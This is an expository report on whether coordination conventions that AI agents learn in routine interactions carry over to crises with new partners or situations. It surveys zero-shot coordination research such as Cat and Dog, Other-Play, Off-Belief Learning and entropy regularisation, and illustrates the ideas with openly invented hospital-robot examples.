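# Whether coordination learned in routine interactions carries over to unforeseen crises

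## Coordination, conventions and what makes a situation a crisis

Agents coordinate when they fit their choices together because they cannot succeed separately. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to one side of the road, and so do two programs that edit the same document without undoing each other's work. Artificial systems increasingly have to coordinate with systems built by others. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robotaxis from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve that meet on the road, and coding agents that run on different companies' language models and write one program together.

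Systems of this kind build up a record of meeting, giving way and handing over work thousands of times without trouble. At some point an operator or a regulator has to decide whether that record is a reason to expect the same in an emergency. It may be a poor reason, because the agents may have learned only each other's habits, or they may have learned something about working with others that would help them with any partner. The results look alike as long as nothing changes. An emergency tends to change several things at once, and then only the more general learning is likely to help.

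### Coordination problems and conventions

Most discussion of coordination starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, two people are talking on the telephone and the line drops. Both want to resume the call, so one must dial while the other waits, and it hardly matters which. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which the parties do well only if their choices fit together and more than one combination fits. Lewis's formal version adds that the parties' interests mostly coincide, and that in at least two of the combinations, each party would do worse by switching alone and nobody would gain if someone else switched alone. If there were only one good combination, sensible parties would usually find it without having to guess what the others would do.

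People who have never faced a problem together can still solve it if one option stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a husband and wife who lose each other in a store. Each tries to think of a meeting place that will be obvious to both, perhaps the lost-and-found desk. Schelling called such an option a focal point. What stands out depends on the time, the place and the people. For example, a mathematician lost in an irregular field might head for its centre of gravity, but only if the person they are trying to meet is also a mathematician.

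When the same coordination problem keeps coming back, people can solve it by following precedent. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes, and residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. They could have left it to the called party, or to the older of the two. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because they expect others to follow it. Lewis's first definition limits every convention to a population and a recurring situation. The population can be as small as two people. In the Oberlin case, a visitor was outside the population, and a call that dropped because the telephone exchange was on fire would have been outside the situation.

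Routine interactions can set a precedent that fits more than one rule. Suppose Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line drops again. Yesterday's success fits both "Ann rings back" and "the caller rings back", but the two rules now conflict. Lewis's remedy is a varied set of past cases, in which Ann placed some of the calls and Ben or somebody else placed the others, so that only one rule fits them all. More cases like yesterday's would not help, because both rules would fit them too.

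People can follow a convention without knowing that it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one, even though it is conventional. A trained agent can easily be in the same position if it never encountered an alternative in training.

### The same problem in trained agents

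In research on artificial agents, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. Researchers usually obtain a cooperative policy through self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. The copies share whatever convention they learned in training, so they score well together even if that convention is arbitrary.

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners that were developed separately. In its mildest form, inter-seed cross-play, the partners come from separate runs of the same training method that differ only in their random numbers, or "seeds". In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) treat success in this test as necessary but not sufficient. If agents trained by the same method cannot work together, there is little reason to expect them to work with unfamiliar partners.

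Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a separately developed partner at the first meeting, without joint training. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask how several designers should train agents that will have to interact in situations nobody can yet specify. The designers may agree on a general training method, but they cannot confer about the particular situation. The paper's example is cars from several manufacturers that meet in novel traffic every day. In the formal problem, though, both agents know the game by the time they meet, and each has had the chance to train on it. Only the partner is new, whereas an emergency also brings an unfamiliar situation.

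### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces Cat and Dog, a game small enough to work through by hand. Alice and Bob share every gain and loss. A wall separates them, and only Alice can see the animal on her side, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the reward, remove the wall, which subtracts 5 but lets Bob see the animal, or bail, which ends the game with a reward of 1. Unless she bails, Bob then either guesses the animal, for +10 if right and −10 if wrong, or bails for 0.5.

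| Alice | Bob | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bails | Has no move | 1 |
| Uses the light (on or off) | Guesses right | 10 |
| Uses the light (on or off) | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Uses the light (on or off) | Bails | 0.5 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |

The light is useful only if it means the same thing to both players. It could mean "on for cat, off for dog", or the reverse. Either convention earns the full 10 in every round when both players follow it, so the payoffs don't favour one over the other. If Alice follows one and Bob acts on the other, the pair loses 10 whichever animal appears. Hayler and colleagues gave the game to language models, which receive the rules as text, so the wording might also provide a focal point.

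Removing the wall, by contrast, lets Bob see the cat, so the pair collects 5 regardless of what either of them believes about lights. Such a choice is a fallback action, meaning one that gives a modest but safe result whatever convention the partner follows.

How sure of Bob does Alice have to be before the light is the better bet? Let q be the probability that Bob shares her convention, and suppose that he guesses either way. Signalling is then worth

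10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

The fallback is worth 5, so signalling beats it only when 20q − 10 > 5, or q > 0.75. If Alice has no idea which convention Bob follows, q is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0 on average, so she would do better to bail.

Lewis did similar calculations for other problems, and the confidence required ranged from 0.5 to about 0.95, depending on the payoffs. In this game, larger losses from a wrong guess would raise the 0.75 threshold, and a more expensive wall would lower it. The threshold also depends on the assumption about Bob. If a Bob who does not share the convention realises this and bails, a failed signal yields 0.5 instead of −10, signalling is worth 9.5q + 0.5, and the confidence Alice needs falls to about 0.47.

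Daily experience with one partner raises q mostly for that partner. After two hundred good rounds, Alice can put q close to 1 for the Bob she knows. *From partners to populations* (2021) gives a mathematical model of this learning. The learner has expectations about the whole community and about each partner, and enough experience with one partner overrides the community-wide expectation for that partner. Some of the learning does carry over to other partners. In a related model, *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), the learner expects partners' meanings to follow a common pattern but vary from one partner to the next. In that model, Alice's confidence in the old Bob partly transfers to a new Bob, and more of it transfers if she has already played with several Bobs who all read the light the same way.

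### Habit and skill

Two different systems could play Alice's role. A habitual Alice turns the light on for a cat because that has always worked. A careful Alice also turns it on, but only because she has reason to think this Bob interprets the light as she does. Without that reason, she would remove the wall. Both earn 10 a round with the usual Bob, so no amount of routine play with him will show which Alice is which. With a stranger who learned the opposite convention, the habitual Alice loses 10 and the careful one earns 5.

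Routine performance can even be misleading. A timid Alice who removes the wall every time earns 5 with everybody. She would rank last of the three on a normal working day, but she would do as well as the careful Alice when a stranger turned up.

The careful Alice has a general skill, one that still works when the partner or the setting is new. Hayler and colleagues discuss several such skills: reasoning about what a partner believes, recognising that no convention is shared, choosing a safe fallback, and forming a convention during play. An agent may have one of these and lack another. In a ten-round version of the game, the fallback guarantees 50 in total, but a pair that uses the early rounds to settle what the signals mean can earn 10 in each round after that. Hayler and colleagues say an agent under-coordinates when it keeps to the fallback and never builds the convention, and over-coordinates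 when it relies on a brittle convention that its partner may not share. They regard under-coordination as the lesser fault, which seems right for strangers who meet once but less obviously right for an emergency that lasts all night.

One way to separate habit from skill is to ask what someone who knew only the rules would learn from a signal. Hu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. If Ben tells Ann that one of her cards is green, then it is green. This is grounded information, and it holds with any partner. If the two have also agreed to mention colour only when a card is playable, Ann can infer that she can play it. With a partner who never made that agreement, the hint no longer has this extra meaning, and Ann may not notice.

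General skill and convention are not always easy to tell apart. In a game from the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Choosing randomly among the nine gives a one-in-nine chance of a match, for an expected score of about 0.11, so the tenth lever is much better, but only if the partner reasons the same way. Ordinary self-play would never lead an agent to the tenth lever, since a pair that trains together can always agree on a lever that scores 1. With a partner trained that way, choosing the tenth lever scores nothing. Some of what looks like general skill is therefore a convention about how to reason, and it fails with partners who do not share it. Removing the wall requires much less, since Bob only has to look.

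Conventions can help strangers coordinate. A driver who has seen thousands of Americans keep right can rely on the next one to do so. Chirra and colleagues give the example of pickup football, where teammates who have never trained together agree before the match who will go in goal. An emergency protocol that every party has adopted is a similarly useful convention, at least for the emergencies its drafters thought of. Private conventions, which particular agents develop between themselves and nobody writes down, are more worrying.

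### What a crisis changes

Lewis's two limits on a convention correspond to two ways of moving outside it. A partner shift is a change from familiar to unfamiliar partners, and a situation shift is a change from familiar to unfamiliar surroundings, rules or tasks. A joint shift is both at once. Transfer is the part of routine coordination performance that remains when conditions change in a way not encountered in training.

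In this report, a crisis is a rare situation, absent from training and past use, in which several conditions change together and failure has serious consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday one and excludes, for example, an engine failure that a crew has rehearsed many times in a simulator. Such a failure is dangerous, but the rehearsed conventions cover it, and a record of good rehearsals is decent evidence of how the crew would handle a real one.

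Six conditions matter most, and all of them can arise in Cat and Dog. The partner may change, as when a replacement Bob comes on shift or Bob's manufacturer updates him overnight. Several new partners may also arrive together, which is a bigger problem if success depends on every one of them. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, and concludes that he will almost certainly never have to pay. The situation may change, so that the animal behind the wall is a fox and the light has no setting for foxes. The payoffs may change, so that the penalty for a wrong guess rises from 10 to 100. Time may run short, with no chance to take the wall down before Bob has to answer. Communication may fail, since Bob can't learn anything from "off" if the bulb might be dead. Finally, the load may grow until Alice has forty rooms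 to watch and falls back on habit.

An agent that copes with each of these changes separately may still fail when two occur together. The careful Alice removes the wall for 5 when she has plenty of time and a relief Bob of unknown habits. She uses the light for 10 when she has the usual Bob and no time. With a relief Bob and no time, she can't remove the wall and the light is as likely to fail as to work, so the best she can do is bail for 1. The habitual Alice uses the light in all three cases, and in the last she loses 10 if the relief Bob learned the opposite convention. Testing the careful Alice on each change separately would show scores of 5 and 10, with no sign that she would get only 1 when the changes were combined.

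## Stating what must carry over, and how to measure it

Nobody can test the claim that a system "coordinates robustly" without knowing what the system was doing when it built up its track record, what will change, and how much of its earlier performance must survive the change.

In an invented example, a hospital's delivery robots meet in narrow corridors. On a normal day, every robot comes from one manufacturer and has a map of the building, and a meeting succeeds if both robots get past each other within thirty seconds. Its managers are worried about an evacuation, when the hospital would borrow robots from another hospital and fire doors would close half the corridors. A drill could refute the claim that at least 90% of meetings will still succeed in such an evacuation. Writing the claim down also makes it obvious that the hospital's record contains no meetings with borrowed robots.

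### Return and transfer

Researchers usually score a pair of agents by its expected return, which is the total reward the pair collects in an episode, averaged over chance. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write it as a function of both policies and the environment. In slightly simplified notation,

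S(π, p, m) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_H],

where π is the agent's policy, p is the partner's policy, m is the environment, and R_t is the reward at step t of an episode that ends at step H. In both papers m changes only how an episode starts, for example where the walls and goals are. A crisis may also change the rules, the payoffs or the time limit, so here m has to cover those too.

The routine record estimates S(π, p₀, m₀), where p₀ is the usual partner and m₀ is the usual situation. The claim about the crisis concerns S(π, p₁, m₁), and only π appears in both.

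Comparing the two returns directly would be unfair to the agent, since an evacuation is harder for everybody. Two reference points help. Let F be the return from the fallback action under the given conditions, and B the return of a team trained for those conditions. Then

G = (S − F) / (B − F)

is 1 if the agent does as well as the trained team, 0 if it does no better than the fallback, and negative if the fallback would have been the better choice. Transfer is the comparison of G in routine with G under the new conditions, with F and B worked out afresh for each.

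In Cat and Dog, F is 5 and B is 10. The habitual Alice has a G of 1 with her usual Bob and −3 with a stranger who learned the opposite convention. The careful Alice's G falls from 1 to 0. The timid Alice has a G of 0 with both partners, so she loses nothing, but only because she had no gain with Bob to begin with. A tester should therefore report both values of G as well as the difference.

B also depends on who the partner is. If a borrowed robot is slow, no other robot could make the pair fast, so a fully trained team would be too high a standard. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, divides an agent's return by the return of a "best response", an agent trained to work with that same partner. By this measure, the methods tested did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. The toolkit then averages the middle half of the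 results, which makes comparisons between methods steadier but leaves out the worst quarter, the results an emergency planner most needs to see.

A reference point can also show that a shortfall has little to do with coordination. In a small grid game from Jha and colleagues, two agents collect reward while they stand on different green squares. On a layout absent from its training, their agent scored 0.931 of the maximum with partners from separate training runs. Even an agent that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955, because it would need three moves to reach its square. Travel time therefore accounted for about two thirds of the missing 0.069.

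### Testing both changes together

The hospital could run four sets of drills, with familiar or new partners in a familiar or new situation. Suppose that they produced these success rates, which are also invented:

| | Familiar situation | New situation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 98% | 90% |
| New partner | 93% | 62% |

New partners alone lower the success rate by 5 points, and the new situation alone lowers it by 8. If these losses added up, the joint shift would lower the rate by 13 points, to 85%. Compounding the two proportional losses also gives about 85%. The actual rate is 62%, so 23 points of the drop appear only in the joint test.

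The robots could fail for the same reason as the careful Alice if they face a stranger and closed doors together. They would use the map to cope with a stranger, but closed doors make it unreliable. They would cope with closed doors by predicting their partner's moves, but a stranger's moves are hard to predict.

Whether 62% is bad depends on what it is compared with. If stopping both robots and calling a porter would clear the corridor in time in 70% of cases, the hospital would be better off doing that. But if even robots trained for this evacuation managed only 65%, the hospital's robots would be doing nearly as well as possible, and the hospital should probably look for the problem in its corridors instead.

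Joint losses are sometimes no larger than the separate ones suggest. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 image classification methods on data that differed from the training data in one or several ways. Several changes at once were usually worse than one, but the hardest change was the loss of a misleading correlation, such as one between an object's shape and its colour, and adding other changes to it made almost no difference. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) tested all 21 pairs of seven factors, including camera and table position, in simulated robot manipulation, and the effects of most pairs did not compound. If the hospital's robots behaved like that, the joint figure would be close to 90%. These systems had no partners to coordinate with,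 so they are weak evidence about the hospital. They do show that the separate results can't determine the joint one, so a joint test is necessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations in a foraging game. Under the joint shift, which they call "socio-situational shift", the strongest earlier method earned about half as much as theirs.

### Why routine skill might carry over, and why it might not

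The argument for transfer is that varied experience makes memorised habits less useful, so training favours general skill. In the grid game with the green squares, a pair that always starts in the same place can succeed by memorising "red goes up, blue goes down". Jha and colleagues moved the agents and the squares at the start of every episode, so that rule would work only by luck, and a policy that took account of where the squares and the other agent were would collect more reward. They also varied the kitchens in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game that is a standard test in this field. Their generator can produce up to about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and training lasted three billion steps, so the agent could have memorised at most a tiny fraction of them. Although it trained only with itself, it also became better at working with new partners.

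This argument is persuasive for whatever varies in training, but less so for everything else. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained across many environments still formed their own conventions. In one Overcooked position, where the agent holds an onion directly below a pot, some of these agents preferred to move left and others to go up or use the pot.

The argument against transfer is that success in routine interactions does not determine what an agent will do in situations that routine data does not cover. Suppose that one training interaction in 10,000 is a crisis, and that each failure lowers the score for that interaction by 10 points. An agent that fails in every crisis then has an average score only 10/10,000 = 0.001 points lower than an agent that never fails. Training that raises the average barely favors the second agent, and a manager who compares average scores will not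 notice the difference. If training contains no crises, failing in them does not lower the score at all, so the training score has no influence on what the agent does when a crisis comes.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the lit bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other. The players therefore don't need to agree on a convention, and a Bob who has learned to check whether the number is odd or even can play with any Alice. Ten pairs trained in self-play did well with their own partners but failed with players from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten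 Alices.

The same thing happens in Overcooked. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, agents scored 163 with copies of themselves and 59 with agents from other training runs. Gessler and colleagues then trained agents, still only in self-play, from a wide range of mid-game positions, including those that arise when separately trained agents meet. The scores rose to 184 and 140, so the gap fell from 104 to 44. Much of the original gap came from unfamiliarity with the positions a new partner creates, rather than from a clash between partners. Similarly, some of the 5 points lost with new partners in the hospital may come from robots ending up in places where they have never had to pass each other.

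*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) makes the point mathematically for a single robot that follows sequences of instructions. A theorem in the paper bounds the difference between the robot's average loss in training and its average loss on new combinations of instructions. The bound is the largest possible loss multiplied by the sum of three measures of how far the test conditions differ from the training conditions, so lowering the training loss doesn't tighten it. The two losses must be close if the conditions are similar, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are close when the conditions differ greatly.

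The two arguments are compatible. The hospital would learn something about borrowed robots from a record of work with robots from six manufacturers, but little about closed fire doors.

### What no learner can guarantee

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved a limit on how far an agent can avoid this problem by learning about each new partner as they interact. In their setting, Alice and Bob play the same game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, and Bob may adapt to what she does. He is forgiving, meaning that if Alice commits to an action from now on, her long-run average payoff will settle at a value that her past mistakes don't affect. Alice wants to do as well in the long run as she would have done with the best single action.

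The proof uses a version of the lever game with N possible actions, each worth 1 if the players match. For any learning method that Alice might use, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a forgiving Bob who defeats it. If Alice's method eventually settles on one action, Bob picks at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that he matches her only on the action she was least likely to choose. If her method never settles, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with an action, picks at random for that long, and only then starts to match her. She nearly always leaves just before staying would have paid. Some methods may do either, and for those a combination of the two Bobs works. Alice's average falls short of the best action by at least

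½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions that is about 0.32 per round, and with very many actions it approaches 0.5.

A real colleague is unlikely to behave like this Bob, who knows Alice's learning method in full and uses that knowledge to thwart her, although he would cooperate if she stopped changing her behavior. For some methods Alice might use, no computer program could play Bob's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable, forgiving partner. The theorem shows that a guarantee of learning to cooperate needs some assumption about the partner, not that such learning usually fails. This is one more reason to state which partners a claim about robustness covers.

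One sufficient assumption is that Alice can discover the long-run value of each action within a fixed time, whatever has happened before. Learning methods with a guarantee exist for partners who meet this assumption, but some ordinary partners don't. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play, which means he responds to the overall frequencies of Alice's past actions. In one of the paper's games, if Alice has played her first action n times, she must play her second action more than n times before Bob follows her. A long routine therefore delays his adjustment to a crisis. After 10,000 ordinary rounds, Alice would have to play her second action more than 10,000 times before he switched, which would take longer than most emergencies last.

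In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) studied more reasonable partners, who learn sensibly and reliably cooperate with one another. A stranger can still fail to cooperate with them at the first meeting, because the group may open every interaction with an arbitrary handshake that the stranger doesn't know. The stranger can learn the handshake from records of the group's members working together. It then needs to imitate them only through the opening, before committing to a strategy that gives a sensible partner reason to cooperate. Logs of the borrowed robots working with one another could therefore be worth having before the hospital needs to evacuate.

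### Edge-case tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to look past the average score. Its tests were modelled on unit tests in software engineering, in which a programmer writes down an awkward input and the correct output. They put an Overcooked agent into ten kinds of awkward situation. In some, the kitchen was odd, for example with an unusual number of objects on the counters. In others, the partner behaved oddly, either blocking a dispenser or standing still as if the player had left the keyboard. When the partner stood still, the agent was supposed to take over its work. The score was the share of attempts in which the agent did the right thing within a time limit.

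None of the trained agents scored above 65%, though higher scores were possible: a hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on the odd kitchens and between 75% and 95% on the two kinds of partner test. Knott and colleagues also measured each trained agent's average reward with 20 unfamiliar simulated partners, and the results often differed from the test scores. When training episodes started from varied positions taken from games between people, test scores rose noticeably while average reward stayed flat or fell. Choosing agents by average reward would have missed this improvement. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated partner, rather than one kind, raised average reward but left test scores about the same.

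These were small agents trained for particular kitchens, so the 65% is not evidence about current systems. The tests also leave out the situations in which conventions matter. Knott and colleagues kept only situations where the right action was obvious, and dropped those where it depended on the partner's preferences. If the partner's hands are empty, for example, fetching an onion and fetching a dish may both be reasonable. The tests are therefore better at finding clumsiness than clashes of convention.

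Later test suites fill part of the gap. Wang and colleagues generated partners with different preferences and kept a set that calls for different responses. Gessler and colleagues added kitchens where the players see different things and, in some cases, must settle on a convention during the game. The methods they tried did poorly in these kitchens, but the coding agents of Chirra and colleagues have since done well. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes a test in which the partner's policy changes halfway through an episode, which is closer to a relief Bob taking over mid-job. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) has the agent play both roles with each of 12 partners, since an agent may be good at only one side of a task. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds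 human partners and counts blocked movements per delivery, which helps distinguish pairs that work together smoothly from pairs that deliver the soup but constantly bump into each other.

Researchers have also asked how different a new partner has to be. Separate runs of one program share all its details, whereas two companies following the same published method would write programs that differ in details. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and Forkel (2026) varied such details for Other-Play, the training method from the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues. They found that, for this method, the usual test between separate runs, which takes less work, was a reasonable guide to the stricter test between differing programs.

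Most of this effort has focused on new partners. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked, and almost all of them test the agent with a new partner in a kitchen where it has already trained.

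## Testing with unfamiliar partners

Most experiments with unfamiliar partners use one of two games, Overcooked or Hanabi, which the agent already knows well.

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Some of the five standard kitchens are so narrow that the cooks have to agree which way round to walk. In another, Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone.

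In Hanabi, the team plays cards in order, from 1 to 5, onto a stack for each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. Three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Players cannot see their own cards, so they depend on hints about colour or rank, which use up a limited supply of tokens, and on knowing what those hints mean. Overcooked players, by contrast, can see the whole kitchen, so they mainly have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

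### Why self-play produces private conventions

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example even smaller than Cat and Dog. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. They score 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they score 1.

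Self-play starts with two copies that choose more or less at random. If both happen to lean slightly towards the first action, leaning further raises their score, so training pushes them until they always choose it and always score 2. In another run, the pair may lean towards the second action first and learn to always choose that instead. Two agents from different runs like these score −2 together. Across many runs, about half the pairings match and half clash, so the average score is 0, although the third action would have guaranteed 1. The training works as intended, because it maximises the score with a copy, and the third action earns only 1 with a copy instead of 2.

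The private conventions in Hanabi are stranger. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play the first card from the left".

Self-play was well regarded when researchers turned to cooperation because it had produced superhuman Go players. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why that success was a poor guide. An agent that expects a perfect opponent plans for the worst, so an opponent's mistake can only help it, but an agent that expects a perfect partner relies on the partner's best move. In one of their examples, the agent takes a route worth 8 if its partner plays well, but the partner plays badly and the agent gets 1, the worst possible result.

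"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tests how well agents work with unfamiliar partners in an environment based on the video game Overcooked. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people, divided the recordings into two sets and trained an imitation model on each. They used one model to train agents and the other as a stand-in for an unfamiliar human. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Agents trained in a group, with several partners, had the same problem. An agent trained with the first human model did much better with the stand-in. The stand-in's poor play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored much higher with it than the self-play agents did.

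Sixty people then played with the agents. The agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would move in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The gap between the two kinds of agent was smaller than with the stand-in, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them.

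They also considered another explanation, that the human model had merely exposed the agent to a wider range of positions. They thought this unlikely, but later experiments by Gessler and colleagues support it considerably. Varying the starting positions narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring, and it also narrowed the gap in Counter Circuit. The 2019 study is therefore good evidence that self-play scores don't predict scores with strangers, but weaker evidence that clashing conventions are the reason.

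### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes arbitrary choices unreliable during training. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the three-action game, the first two actions can swap names. In Hanabi, any colour can swap with any other. Before each training episode, each copy of the agent receives a random relabelling, so that what one copy treats as the first action may be the second action for its partner. The agent then learns to maximise

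J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ is a random relabelling and J is the return of the pair.

An agent that always chooses the first action now meets a partner who seems to choose the second in half the episodes, so its average payoff is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. The third action still earns 1, so the agent learns to choose it. In Cat and Dog, the same procedure makes a light signal worth 0 on average, and Alice learns to remove the wall.

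Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other designer can do no better than to use it too, provided the game has no labels to act as focal points. The guarantee covers only partners who also use Other-Play. Other-Play also requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Gessler and colleagues had to specify them separately for each kitchen.

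Some conventions also survive the relabelling. Two Hanabi players might agree that a hint about colour means "play this card" and a hint about rank means "keep it". Shuffling the colours doesn't change that agreement, and another pair could adopt the reverse. Other-Play therefore prepares an agent for partners who might choose differently among interchangeable options, but not for partners whose conventions rest on real differences between the options, as most written conventions do.

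### Off-Belief Learning

In 2021, Hu and colleagues instead changed how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. The designer picks a reference policy, usually random play. At each step, the agent infers the likely hidden facts as if the reference policy had made every move so far. It then chooses the best action, assuming that all players will reason as it does from now on.

In Cat and Dog, suppose Bob sees the light come on. An Alice who acts at random would turn it on as often for a dog as for a cat, so he learns nothing from it. A guess is worth 0 on average and bailing is worth 0.5, so he bails. Alice can work this out. She expects 0.5 from turning on the light, 1 from bailing and 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall.

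Off-Belief Learning must treat the past and the future differently to work here. If Alice trained with a random partner, she would expect Bob to ignore the animal in front of him and pick "cat", "dog" or "bail" with equal probability. Removing the wall would then be worth (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8, so she would bail for 1 instead. With Off-Belief Learning, she can distrust signals and still rely on Bob to use what he can see.

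For a given reference policy, the method has only one solution, so in principle separate runs produce the same agent. In Hanabi, the first level of the method, which takes hints literally and uses no conventions, scored 20.92 when playing with itself. The second level uses the first as its reference policy. It assumes that past moves were sensible, so if a partner passes up a move that looks good, it infers that the partner has information it lacks. Further levels add more such inferences in a fixed order.

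The method needs a simulator that can generate imagined pasts, and it takes much more computing than ordinary self-play. Forkel and colleagues report more than 240 hours for one run of six levels in two-player Hanabi, compared with a little over 40 for self-play. The method suits partners who give informative hints and take hints at face value. It cannot discover a convention that a group of people happened to write down. It is also of little use in games that have nothing like the wall. Gessler and colleagues did not test it, but they expected it to do poorly in kitchens where the players have to invent a code as they go.

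### Entropy regularisation

A much simpler remedy is to reward the agent during training for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices among actions. A coefficient, α, sets the size of this bonus. When the bonus is large, an accidental preference for one action no longer reinforces itself. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having the agent always take its most likely action.

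The three-action game shows why this can work. Against a partner who chooses almost at random, the first and second actions each score an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or one third of a point, while the third scores 1, so the third becomes the most likely choice in every run. In experiments by Forkel and colleagues, separate runs began to agree once α passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. They also proved that every cooperative game of this general kind has such a threshold, above which training reaches the same policy from any starting point. The proof covers idealised training with exact gradients, and they conjecture that the result also holds for ordinary, noisy training.

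In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 in IPPO, a standard self-play method, increased the inter-seed cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at about 24.5. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. This approach doesn't require the designer to supply a list of symmetries or a simulator of imagined pasts.

But an agent that learns among near-random partners gives up on anything that requires a reliable one. Forkel and colleagues varied the number of points deducted for removing the wall in Cat and Dog. When the deduction was 3, the agents learned to remove it. When it was 8, removing the wall would still have earned 2 points, but Bob misnamed the animal so often in training that this was too risky, and Alice learned to bail for 1. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed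 only when α was so high that the agents could hardly learn at all. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Overcooked V2, Gessler and colleagues' successor to Overcooked, where cross-play caught up only after self-play had become much worse.

### Partner populations

A designer can expose the agent to many conventions instead of discouraging them. The designer first builds a population of partners, then trains one agent to get the best average score across them. These methods differ mainly in how they build the population.

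Fictitious Co-Play trains several self-play pairs from different random seeds, which gives them different habits, and saves copies of each from early, middle and late in training, so that some partners are unskilled. Maximum Entropy Population, from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), adds a bonus for variety across the whole population, then trains the agent more often with some partners than with others, depending on its learning progress. CoMeDi trains each new partner to do badly with the existing partners, which pushes it to find a different way to play. To keep the new partner from recognising the existing partners and sabotaging them instead, CoMeDi also trains it to cooperate from positions that arise in play with them.

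GAMMA and GOAT generate partners rather than drawing them from a finite list. GAMMA trains a generative model on recordings of simulated partners. Each setting of the model's hidden variables produces a different partner, and some blend the habits of recorded partners. GOAT searches the same kind of model for partners with whom the agent currently does badly. Because the model was trained on cooperative play, the search tends to find partners who are hard to work with rather than partners who deliberately sabotage the task.

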